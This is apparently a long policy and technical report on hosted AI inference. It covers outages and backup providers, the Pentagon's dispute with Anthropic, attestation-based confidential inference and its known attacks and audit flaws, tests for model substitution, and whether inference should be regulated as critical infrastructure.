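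The cause made little difference that morning to customers who had paid for two of the three services. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a series of notices to its staff and students, covered both Claude and every application that relied on OpenAI's models. Some services kept working. Notebookcheck lists Gemini as the only one of the four major services without an official outage notice, and *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages* reports that xAI's European API stayed up. A Grok customer with access to the European servers might therefore have been able to switch regions instead of models.

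### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted cloud services across the region. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* describes these as the first strikes in modern conflict to explicitly target large commercial data centres. Some Bedrock customers may have lost access to a model, but Jabbour doesn't establish this or name any AI model service that stopped.

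The strikes still matter for AI services because they defeated a standard form of backup. Cloud companies divide a region into zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, and customers spread their work across several zones. This protects them well against a fire or a failed transformer, but much less against an enemy who can hit several sites in the same region.

An affected insurance platform in the UAE wanted to move its work abroad temporarily, and AWS was helping. But local rules required insurance data to stay in the country, so the move needed a regulator's approval. Those rules could have blocked the move even if another region had plenty of free machines.

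Moving inference to another region should be easier than moving a customer database, because the model's weights are the same everywhere and each request contains most of the data it needs. But the new region must have suitable chips, and the prompts may contain records that the company can't legally send there.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A service can also become unavailable to one customer while it runs normally for everyone else. The US military began using Claude in operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

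Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded on February 24, 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses" and gave it three days to do so. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, but that Anthropic would serve the Pentagon for up to six more months, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within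 180 days, by September 2.

The department therefore expected to need months to replace a model it considered dangerous. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude. That figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the remaining workflows may include the hardest ones to move. The department also said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

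Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had used two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record that the government offered to justify its actions "slim". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and to bar it from contractors' defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

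The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. The judges had asked earlier whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them, which also matters for availability. A company that can update a customer's copy remotely may be able to disable it. A customer that fully controls its copy can keep it running through a dispute, but has to maintain it without help.

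On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to do so. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in effect for now.

The designation and the court rulings didn't stop the public Claude service, but the June export order cut off public access to two models. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then took both offline overnight for everyone, including customers in good standing with the company and the government, presumably because it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality.

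An AI company's own suppliers can also withdraw. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and said that SpaceX might need the capacity back. Ninety days' notice would give Anthropic time to plan, but finding another data centre full of AI chips in that time could be difficult.

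### The arithmetic of a second provider

Suppose that each of two providers is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is the product of the two:

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours = 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year

The estimate that a second provider cuts downtime from 44 hours a year to about 13 minutes assumes that the two providers fail independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud company that both use. Both are then down together for a fifth of 44 hours, or 8.8 hours. Their remaining downtime, 0.4% of the year for each, still overlaps by chance for about 8 minutes. The total is roughly 9 hours, about 40 times the first estimate.

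In general, if each provider is down for a fraction p of the time and a fraction c of that downtime has a shared cause, then

time both are down ≈ c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

Even if only 1% of each provider's downtime has a cause shared with the other, the time both are down triples to about 39 minutes a year. This customer would gain more from finding two providers with no shared causes of failure than from halving each provider's downtime.

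Estimates that treat outages as independent can be too optimistic. ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and claude.ai 0.6%, so if their outages were independent, they would overlap for about 11 minutes a year. On the morning of September 3 they overlapped for 93 minutes by Ticong's count, about eight years' worth. One long overlap doesn't prove a shared cause, since an average of 11 minutes a year could also mean one such overlap every eight years. But Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity failing together on another morning, in June 2024.

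Failures can cluster in the same hours even when two companies share no supplier. Of the 15 incidents Anthropic logged between August 12 and 26, 11 began between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. in New York, when American offices are busy and engineers are likely to be making changes. If two providers had all their downtime in the same quarter of the week, the 13 minutes would become 52, even without a shared cause. Most customers would also want the service during those hours.

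Customers usually can't calculate c, because providers rarely disclose which data centres and networks serve each request. They can still choose a backup that differs from their main service in as many ways as possible, including owner, cloud company and location.

Customers can also add a shared cause of failure themselves. If one gateway forwards requests to both providers and is down 0.1% of the time, it adds almost nine hours a year when neither provider is reachable. The gateway makes switching providers easy, but it then causes nearly all the remaining downtime. A second gateway helps, provided that one bad update can't reach both gateways at once.

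### What switching takes

The 13-minute figure also holds only if switching is instantaneous. A typical outage lasts an hour and a half, so 44 hours of downtime a year means about 29 outages. If engineers take half an hour to notice each one and redirect the work, the company loses nearly 15 hours a year even though the second provider is almost always available. Software that switches automatically can reduce this to minutes, but the company has to build and test it beforehand.

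A customer that switches to a second provider also needs a high enough request limit there. New accounts often have low limits, and a contract that allows 100 requests a minute can't cover a hospital that sends 2,000. Some providers sell reserved capacity, which the customer pays for all year but needs for only a few days. Pay-as-you-go capacity is cheaper, but the customer may not find out that none is left until it tries to use it.

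Data agreements can also delay a switch to a backup model. A hospital needs a second contract that covers patients' records, and a company that requires zero data retention (ZDR) has to check whether the backup model allows it. Lawyers can take weeks over this. An engineer who skips this step during an outage may breach confidentiality.

The backup model must also behave enough like the usual one. Two models may both write good English but format tool calls differently, refuse different requests or interpret the same instruction differently. Suppose a benefits office's usual model marks 8% of cases as urgent. Staff will fall behind if the backup marks 25%, and they may miss people in danger if it marks 2%. The office could test this by running a few hundred old cases through both models each month, and should repeat the test after either company changes its model.

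Ticong suggests removing the main model for a while, as a drill, to see whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. Agents need a harder drill in which the model becomes unavailable halfway through a job. The backup has to receive a record of what the first agent did, or it may repeat a payment the first agent already sent.

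### When everyone switches at once

Drills can't show what happens when thousands of other customers need the same backup. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that activity rose on Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot during another ChatGPT outage.

Suppose one provider handles 40% of all requests and its rivals handle the other 60%, using 80% of their capacity. At full capacity, the rivals can serve 75% of all requests. If the first provider fails and all its customers switch to the rivals, a quarter of all requests go unanswered, which may include requests from people who never used the failed provider.

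Switching providers also means that each request requires more computation at first. A coding session might contain 100,000 tokens, of which only 5,000 are new since the last request. The usual provider has the rest in its KV cache, but the backup has to process all 100,000, or 20 times as many. The remaining providers' workload could therefore grow considerably more than the number of requests they receive, at a time when they have the least spare capacity.

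Providers can slow down new customers, reject long requests or serve customers with reserved capacity first. These measures protect the service, but they make access depend on a customer's contract rather than the urgency of its need. An ambulance service on an ordinary plan could have to wait behind an advertising agency that paid for priority.

### Keeping a model on the premises

A local open-weight model avoids the rush, since nobody else can use up its capacity. It also keeps working if the internet connection fails, and a provider can't switch off a copy that runs entirely on the customer's machines. Notebookcheck recommends a local model as a fallback, though it says such models don't match the large hosted ones. It mentions Meta's free Muse Glimmer, which runs on a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory.

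A weaker model may be good enough to draft letters or summarise notes, but one that often makes mistakes when repairing complicated software could create more work than it saves. The company has to test the weaker model on the tasks it would need done during an outage.

Capacity matters as much as quality. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory. The 70-billion-weight model described earlier takes up 140 GB, which leaves about 500 GB for the KV cache. Each conversation of 10,000 tokens needs 3.3 GB, so the server can hold about 150 conversations at once, and somewhat fewer in practice because the engine needs memory too. That might be enough for a hospital's emergency department, but probably not for all the hospital's staff.

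A server that sits unused for 99.5% of the year is expensive, and its software may be out of date when the hospital needs it. Running some routine tasks on it every day spreads the cost and shows that it still works. The hospital then has to decide which of those tasks to stop in an emergency, and it needs separate power or a second site if the server is to keep running when the building fails.

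## Can customers check what a provider does with their requests?

A company that runs a model on its own server can inspect that server, but customers of a hosted service see only the answers. They have to trust the provider not to read or keep their requests, and to run the model it advertises. Customers can put canary credentials in their requests, which are fake passwords or keys that trigger an alert when someone uses them, but these don't detect someone who reads the requests without trying the credentials.

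### How a sealed server identifies itself

Confidential inference is meant to stop the provider from reading prompts even if it wants to. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a chip designed so that the machine's operator cannot read what runs inside. Any operator could claim to have one, so the chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. Tinfoil, which sells inference on such hardware, describes a process with five main steps:

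1. When the server starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, including the firmware, the operating system and the inference engine. Engineers call this measurement. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The software in the protected area creates two matching keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that key stays inside.
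3. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the public key. The signature traces back to a secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in a public log of released software.
5. If both checks pass, the customer's software encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

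Apple's version encrypts the prompt with a separate key and releases that key only to servers that pass the checks.

A matching fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. Somebody still has to read the code to find out whether it saves prompts. Tinfoil publishes its code and builds it so that an auditor can rebuild the program and get the same fingerprint. The log makes it hard to run a secret version for one customer, because the customer's software won't connect to a version that is missing from the log, and anybody can find a version that is in it.

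AI chips need their own attestation because the main processor passes the prompt to them. Cohere, an AI developer, offers a service that attests both the main processor and the AI chips. The service's report also confirms that debugging is off. Otherwise, an operator could use debugging tools to look inside.

### Who does the checking

Apple, Google and Meta use this general design for AI features on phones, but differ in how much they let outsiders check. The table draws on Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) and Tinfoil's documentation.

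| System | Main hardware | What the customer's device relies on | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, and Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | A signed fingerprint that matches a public log | All production software, and some source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's TPU chips | A key that Google gives only to servers that pass its internal checks | Published fingerprints and a summary of an outside audit |
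| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and Nvidia H100 chips | AMD's signature and a log kept by Cloudflare | Software, for eligible researchers, but not the models or system prompts |
| Tinfoil | Intel or AMD processors and Nvidia chips | The manufacturer's signature and a public log | Source code that anyone can rebuild |

Google's design requires the most trust in the provider. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), an audit that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, describes how a central Google system checks each server's attestation and issues an authorisation token. The phone relies on Google's key service to decrypt its data only for a server with such a token. A rogue administrator should therefore be unable to read prompts, but the auditors concluded that Google "as a whole organization" could decide to expose them. As of November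 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the text. In theory, fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for trust by letting a computer work on data without decrypting it, but the auditors found the best known methods many orders of magnitude too slow for AI.

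Apple's phones do more of the checking, but Apple also makes the phones and the original servers. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, notes that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the attestation guarantees. The service expanded to Google's cloud in 2026. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation of the most sensitive components there depends on at least two independent vendors, but Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

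Meta relies on outside chip makers and has Cloudflare sign its log entries. Apple's log uses cryptography to make removed entries detectable. Meta's log is simpler, so its users depend more on Cloudflare to keep the record complete. Meta also stops its engine from reusing the KV cache between requests, which prevents timing leaks but requires extra computing.

These designs can also protect people from targeted attacks. Apple, Google and Meta send requests through other companies' relays, which hide the user's internet address. An intruder who controlled one server would therefore struggle to steer a particular person's requests to it.

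### What the protection costs

The measured slowdowns are mostly small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that an Nvidia H100 processed 4% to 8% less text in confidential mode, and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of throughput, but the larger of the two models it tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than in normal mode.

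*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential computing on Nvidia's newer B200 reduced performance by only 1% to 3% with a carefully configured engine, but by 30% to 40% with standard configurations. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small, but they also reported the large losses with standard settings. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal speed, which is close to the paper's best result.

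Configuration therefore matters more than the choice of chip. A provider that normally needs 100 chips would need about 105 with a 5% loss and 154 with a 35% loss.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server processors that requires physical access. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing through. These processors encrypt the same data at the same memory location the same way each time, so patterns in the recording can reveal secrets. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

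The most valuable secrets were the keys that sign attestation reports, because someone with such a key can make an unprotected server look protected. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the main processor. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix because its design does not cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position, according to The Hacker News (2025), which reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

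This position is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers on the internet, but less so for one worried about the provider, because the provider or its data-centre company has physical access to the machine. A criminal might not need to enter the provider's building. If the customer's software accepts any genuine processor, the criminal could take a key from a machine they own and use it to pass off a fake server somewhere else as genuine.

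Accepting only listed machines makes that much harder. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in its system, and Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines. Apple also uses two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's signing key shouldn't be enough. These measures don't protect a prompt on a listed machine that someone has already tampered with.

Meta's system also leaves some data unencrypted, because the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between chips. Meta argues that these connections are hard to tap because they are so fast and no commercial equipment exists for doing it. That may be true, but nobody had publicly demonstrated an attack on modern server memory either until TEE.fail in 2025. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink.

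### Flaws inside the attested software

Programmers' mistakes can defeat the protection without any special equipment. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's system before its launch. It found 28 problems, eight of them severe, including four in how the system proved what it was running:

- The server loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used them to add code that copied messages, and the attestation would still have looked valid.
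- The fingerprint left out hardware descriptions supplied by the host machine. A false description could have given the host access to protected memory.
- The user's device believed the processor's own claim about which security updates it had, so an out-of-date processor could have passed as a current one.
- Reports contained nothing tied to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into one server could have kept using its old report on a fake server.

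Meta completely fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four before launch, leaving eight minor ones unresolved. Its devices now send a random number that the server must include in the signed report, so an old report no longer works. Trail of Bits thinks other companies are likely to make similar mistakes.

Apple's system has had at least one serious flaw as well. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records that an attacker in a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information. According to Cyber Security News, the flaw could let an attacker write files with full control while a server was starting and redirect data about the server's operation. Apple fixed the flaw and paid the researcher who reported it $150,000. The case suggests that opening the system to outsiders helps, since a researcher found the flaw and had a financial reason to report it.

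Attestation also can't detect an ordinary bug in an approved program. Tinfoil, for example, runs vLLM inside its protected area. If a bug in a vLLM release sent one customer's answer to another, the attestation would still correctly identify that release, and the customer's software would connect to it.

### What remains visible outside

Confidential inference hides the text of a request but not the fact that someone sent it. An NCC Group (2025) audit of WhatsApp's system concluded that any practical version carries some unavoidable risk of traffic analysis, the method behind Whisper Leak. NCC Group also found that timing could in some circumstances reveal who was behind the relay in Google's system. Google calls the risk theoretical because traffic from many users makes it hard to match requests to people.

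Some features deliberately send text outside the protected servers. When a prompt requires current information, Meta's model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters, allows up to five per prompt and doesn't attach the user's identity. But a short query about a rare disease and a small town could identify somebody. Users can see the queries and turn searching off.

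The protection also covers a prompt only once it is encrypted, so an ordinary router can still read any prompt that passes through it unencrypted on the way to the protected server. The customer's software may never check the attestation, as was presumably the case in the Phala breach.

### Has the provider swapped the model?

A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. If the advertised model costs $10 per million tokens to run and the substitute costs $1, swapping every request saves 90%. Swapping one request in ten saves only 9% but is much harder to notice.

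*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that providers substitute one model for another. It studied "shadow APIs", services that resell official models while avoiding regional restrictions, and found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of them. In tests of usefulness, safety and model identity, three services often behaved differently from the official versions, and some endpoints gave answers consistent with a different model from the one advertised.

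These tests don't establish a rate of fraud, because they covered only three services and matching answers to a model is not proof. But they do cast doubt on the affected papers. A scientist who reported that a certain model failed a safety test may have tested a different model.

Protected hardware can show which model a provider is running if the fingerprint covers the weights. Tinfoil includes the weights it uses in its public log, which lets a customer's software detect a swap. Meta logs a fingerprint of its model but keeps the model private, so outsiders can tell when it changes but can't examine it. Most services don't offer attestation, so their customers need other ways to check.

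### Why the same model gives different answers

Customers can't check a provider just by sending the same question to two services and comparing the answers. Providers may add their own system prompts, choose different sampling settings or store the weights at lower precision. Even with identical settings, small numerical differences can change the text.

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but do far more additions. The order of those additions can depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

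Usually the difference is too small to matter, but it can decide the near-ties that GRIEF's replay rule dismisses. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer may be very different.

### Testing a service from outside

Statistical tests compare many answers from a service with answers from a copy of the model that the tester trusts, either run from downloaded weights or reached through the developer's official API. Beyond that, the tester needs only ordinary access to the service.

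*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests a service by ranking its answers against those of a reference model. In outline, the tester takes one answer from the service and, say, 99 from the reference model, then ranks all 100 by how typical they are of the reference model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. If its answers to many prompts cluster near one end, its model differs from the reference. The researchers tried the test on three public services and on deliberate changes that included lowering the model's precision, training it further and replacing it with a different model.

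An honest service with unusual settings can fail such a test. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's system prompt could cause false positives in tests of written answers. Its method instead offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one the model chooses. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions tested, which shows that it can detect a swap but not how often it would wrongly flag an honest provider. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a provider's system prompt or sampling settings could change tool choices too.

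*API-TAIL* (2026) directly measured how often its test wrongly flags honest endpoints, using 26 of them reached through OpenRouter. The test looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature, the setting that controls how random answers are. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

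This is good for such a subtle fraud. Other tests, when they allowed for the same honest variations, had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. But it isn't good enough to publicly accuse a company after one test. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints cheated, and the test caught 69% of cheats and wrongly flagged 6.9% of honest endpoints, it would flag about 35 cheats and 66 honest endpoints. Only about a third of the accusations would be right.

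Repeating the test on the flagged endpoints would raise that share to 84% if the errors were independent. They might not be, since an honest provider with unusual settings could fail the test every time.

A dishonest provider can also evade tests by swapping in a different model at random, or by recognising test questions and sending them to the genuine model. A customer who buys a closed model directly from its developer usually has no independent copy to compare it with. Statistical tests can detect that a reseller's version of a model differs from the developer's, but not whether the developer has quietly changed both.

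### Recomputing the answer

Someone with the weights can check a particular answer by running the model on it, and *DiFR* (2025) describes how to do this despite rounding. The checker feeds in the prompt and the finished answer together, and the model computes the probabilities for every token in one pass. The engine can process the tokens in parallel, as in prefill, which is about three to five times as fast as generating them. Checking 1% of answers therefore adds less than half a percent to the bill, though a long prompt can raise this if the checker has to process it again.

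Sampling involves chance, so the provider and the checker also need to share the seed that generated the random numbers. As a simplified example, suppose the model gives "not" a probability of 90%, "also" 6% and "then" 4%. A random number between 0 and 0.90 selects "not", one from 0.90 to 0.96 selects "also", and anything higher selects "then". If the number was 0.93, the answer should contain "also". A tiny rounding difference won't change that, but a different model may well give a different token. Rounding can make an honest provider's token differ from the checker's only when the random number is very close to a boundary.

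*DiFR* also proposes that the provider send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. The checker can then compare more than the output text, but the provider has to change its inference engine to produce the record.

The chance of missing a fraud depends on how many answers the checker examines and how much rounding error it tolerates. If the provider substitutes 10% of answers, a random sample of 50 will include at least one substitute 99.5% of the time. If it substitutes 1%, the same sample size will include one only about 40% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 300 answers. These are the chances of sampling a substitute, which the checker must then recognise.

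The main obstacle is that the method requires the model's weights, which for a closed model only the developer, or someone it trusts, has. The developer could use the method to check a cloud company that runs its model, but the customer would have to trust the developer's report. An outside checker would also have to read the prompts, so one more company could leak them.

Engines that always give the same output for the same input would make checking much easier, because any mismatch would then be suspicious. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens in the usual fast way, then checks several at a time with a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the checker's and recomputes the rest. *Vosti* (2026) goes further and presents an engine designed to allow a mathematical proof that a request's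 output depends only on its own history and the engine's configuration. One customer's request should then be unable to change another's answer. The proof covers only the engine, so customers still need attestation or recomputation to know that the provider runs it.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could let a customer check which weights produced an answer without having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it produces a proof that running the prompt through those weights gave that answer. Designers can make the chance of accepting a false proof negligibly small.

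Checking a proof can be quick, but producing one takes far more computing than answering the question, because the provider has to prove that it did an enormous number of multiplications correctly. Rounding adds to the difficulty, since the proof has to follow an exact calculation and ordinary chips approximate.

Even a perfect proof that the provider computed the answer correctly doesn't show that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. Customers can easily check this when the model's weights are open, but for a closed model they have to take the developer's word. The proof also doesn't stop the provider from reading or saving the prompt.

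### What each method establishes

| Method | What it can show | Who can check | Use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with a public log | Which software handles the prompt, and which weights if the log covers them | The customer's own software, if it trusts the chip makers | Yes, in Apple's and Meta's phone features; some inference providers also offer it |
| Attestation checked by the provider | That a rogue employee has not replaced the software | The provider and its auditors | Yes, in Google's phone features |
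| Statistical tests | That a service's answers differ from a reference | Anyone with a trusted reference | Mostly researchers and a few testing sites |
| Recomputation | That a given answer fits the claimed weights and settings | Someone with the weights, the prompt and usually the seed | No known routine use by customers |
| Cryptographic proof | That committed weights produced the answer | Anyone with the proof and the commitment | Not for large models |

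Phone users currently benefit most from attestation. PPC Land reports that Meta uses its system for WhatsApp's Incognito Chat and for tasks such as summarising messages. Apple's expansion was still a preview in summer 2026, with its full protections arriving gradually, according to InfoQ (2026). A bank that buys an ordinary API with zero data retention (ZDR) may be sending far more sensitive text. But it usually gets only a contract and an auditor's report, and its software has no attestation to check before it sends a prompt.

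## Should AI inference be regulated as critical infrastructure?

In the United States, designating AI as critical infrastructure would give the industry a lead agency, better information and some free help, but few binding duties. Customers who have only a contract and an auditor's report would still have no regulator inspecting the provider for them. The UK and the EU rely more on duties set by law, and some of their rules probably already apply to hosted models.

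### What designation does in the United States

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and information technology (IT). Each has a lead agency, formally called a "sector risk management agency". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the system and leads eight of the sectors.

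A report that CISA prepared for the Department of Homeland Security (2021) lists a lead agency's legal responsibilities: assessing the sector's risks, sharing information about threats, running exercises, supporting companies during incidents and recommending security measures. Companies can decline the recommendations. The Congressional Research Service notes that results often depend on whether private owners are willing to take part, invest and report problems.

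A lead agency can set minimum security requirements only if another law already lets it regulate the industry, although the American Security Project describes lead agencies as having this authority. Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022) quotes CISA's view that regulatory authority is a central reason for choosing one agency over another. An AI sector led by a regulator could therefore be very different from one led by CISA, which mostly offers advice and support.

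Designation as critical infrastructure would bring some useful support. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often provided free.

The main binding duty comes from CIRCIA, a 2022 law that will require companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA was still finalising the detailed rule in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

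The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) presents this duty as a result of designation, but large inference providers may have to report even without it. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* points out that data centres already belong to the IT sector, and CISA's 2024 draft of the rule covered most organisations in any sector that were too big to count as small businesses. The reports go to CISA, not to customers, so Notion wouldn't necessarily have learned any sooner under the rule that Fireworks had lost its data.

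### The case for designation

ARI's August 2026 report, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, starts from a gap in companies' incentives. A developer has good commercial reasons to protect its own models and customers, but that protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". No company has the same reason to protect a nearby substation or a hospital that depends on a rival's model.

Many services rely on a few models, so a single flaw or attack could affect all of those services at once. AI data centres depend on power and communications that their owners don't control. Most have backup power for only a short time, and a large power transformer can take months or years to replace. Data centres in different places may send their traffic through the same few exchange points, so an attack on one exchange could cut off several data centres. ARI argues that hostile states already see these weaknesses,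 and cites Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres.

ARI wants the president to name a lead agency, identify the most important AI companies and have the intelligence services assess threats to them. It also wants Congress to direct CISA to audit AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable security standards. That last proposal goes well beyond designation and would be regulation in the ordinary sense.

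One argument for regulation is the effect of data centres on the power grid, which would matter even if nobody depended on AI. If a grid disturbance makes a cluster of large data centres disconnect at once, the sudden loss of demand can destabilise the power supply for a whole region. Grid and data centre operators need to plan for this together, although the same is true for large data centres that run no AI.

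Other parts of ARI's argument have little to do with inference. ARI warns that tiny losses of data on a network can stall a training run, but that doesn't interrupt a service people already use. Theft of model weights could harm national security without interrupting service either. Protecting a valuable American technology may be good policy, but it's a different aim from keeping essential services running, and ARI tends to treat evidence for one as evidence for both.

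### CISA's criteria applied to inference

CISA's 2021 framework lists five questions about a proposed sector, and ARI condenses them into four criteria. The sector must be coherent, its disruption must be debilitating, existing governance must leave a gap, and coordination must bring a benefit. CISA describes the process as deliberation, "not a fixed algorithm", but it recommends designation when the answer to every question is yes.

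Inference would be a more coherent sector than the one ARI proposes, which stretches from chip factories to the platforms that serve models, because all inference providers do roughly the same job. Its boundaries would still be hard to draw. A router may run no models, while Amazon runs models, rents out chips and owns data centers. Some of the marketplace sellers that Dragos traced appeared to be working from home, so a workable definition would need a minimum size or some other test of importance.

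The American Security Project proposes a different boundary, with AI data centres as the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. That boundary suits physical threats such as fires, power cuts and drone attacks. But gateway break-ins, sampling faults and stolen prompts can happen in a data centre that is working normally, so a sector defined by buildings could miss much of what goes wrong with inference.

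Debilitating disruption is the hardest criterion to meet. CISA asks whether disruptions "could" lead to debilitating effects, while ARI's version and the legal definition both use "would". Losing every hosted model during a military operation could plausibly do grave harm, but there is much less evidence that it would. The outages researchers have studied did limited damage, though most involved one provider and the criterion concerns the loss of the whole sector.

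No general federal standard specifies how secure or available an AI inference provider must be. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, covers only the government's own use. The American Security Project estimates that 70% to 77% of critical infrastructure operators are private and therefore outside it. Health privacy law and bank supervision cover only particular customers or kinds of data.

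Coordination would probably help too, because each provider sees only its own part of a problem that affects several. Dragos caught somebody using keys stolen from two providers on the same server, and programmers had copied one security flaw from engine to engine. But companies can share warnings without a new sector, so this criterion supports better coordination more clearly than it supports designation.

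The case therefore turns on debilitating harm, for which the public evidence is thin outside defence.

### Four objections

The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours limited regulation, argues that "critical infrastructure" is already far too broad. The official categories include casinos, perfume makers and office buildings, and by CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for more than half the US economy. Mercatus was writing in early 2024 about the use of AI inside other sectors, but its objection applies equally to an AI sector.

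The critical infrastructure list is broad because officials designed the system after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to share information, and including more companies meant more chances to spot a threat. This breadth causes trouble when Congress attaches duties to the same list. A law that regulated everyone in an "AI infrastructure" sector could impose the same duties on a hosting company with five employees as on OpenAI.

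The Mercatus Center would prefer a short list of systemically important systems. ARI also wants the government to identify systemically important companies within the AI sector. They disagree about whether to create a critical infrastructure sector for AI, but both would focus on a small number of organisations.

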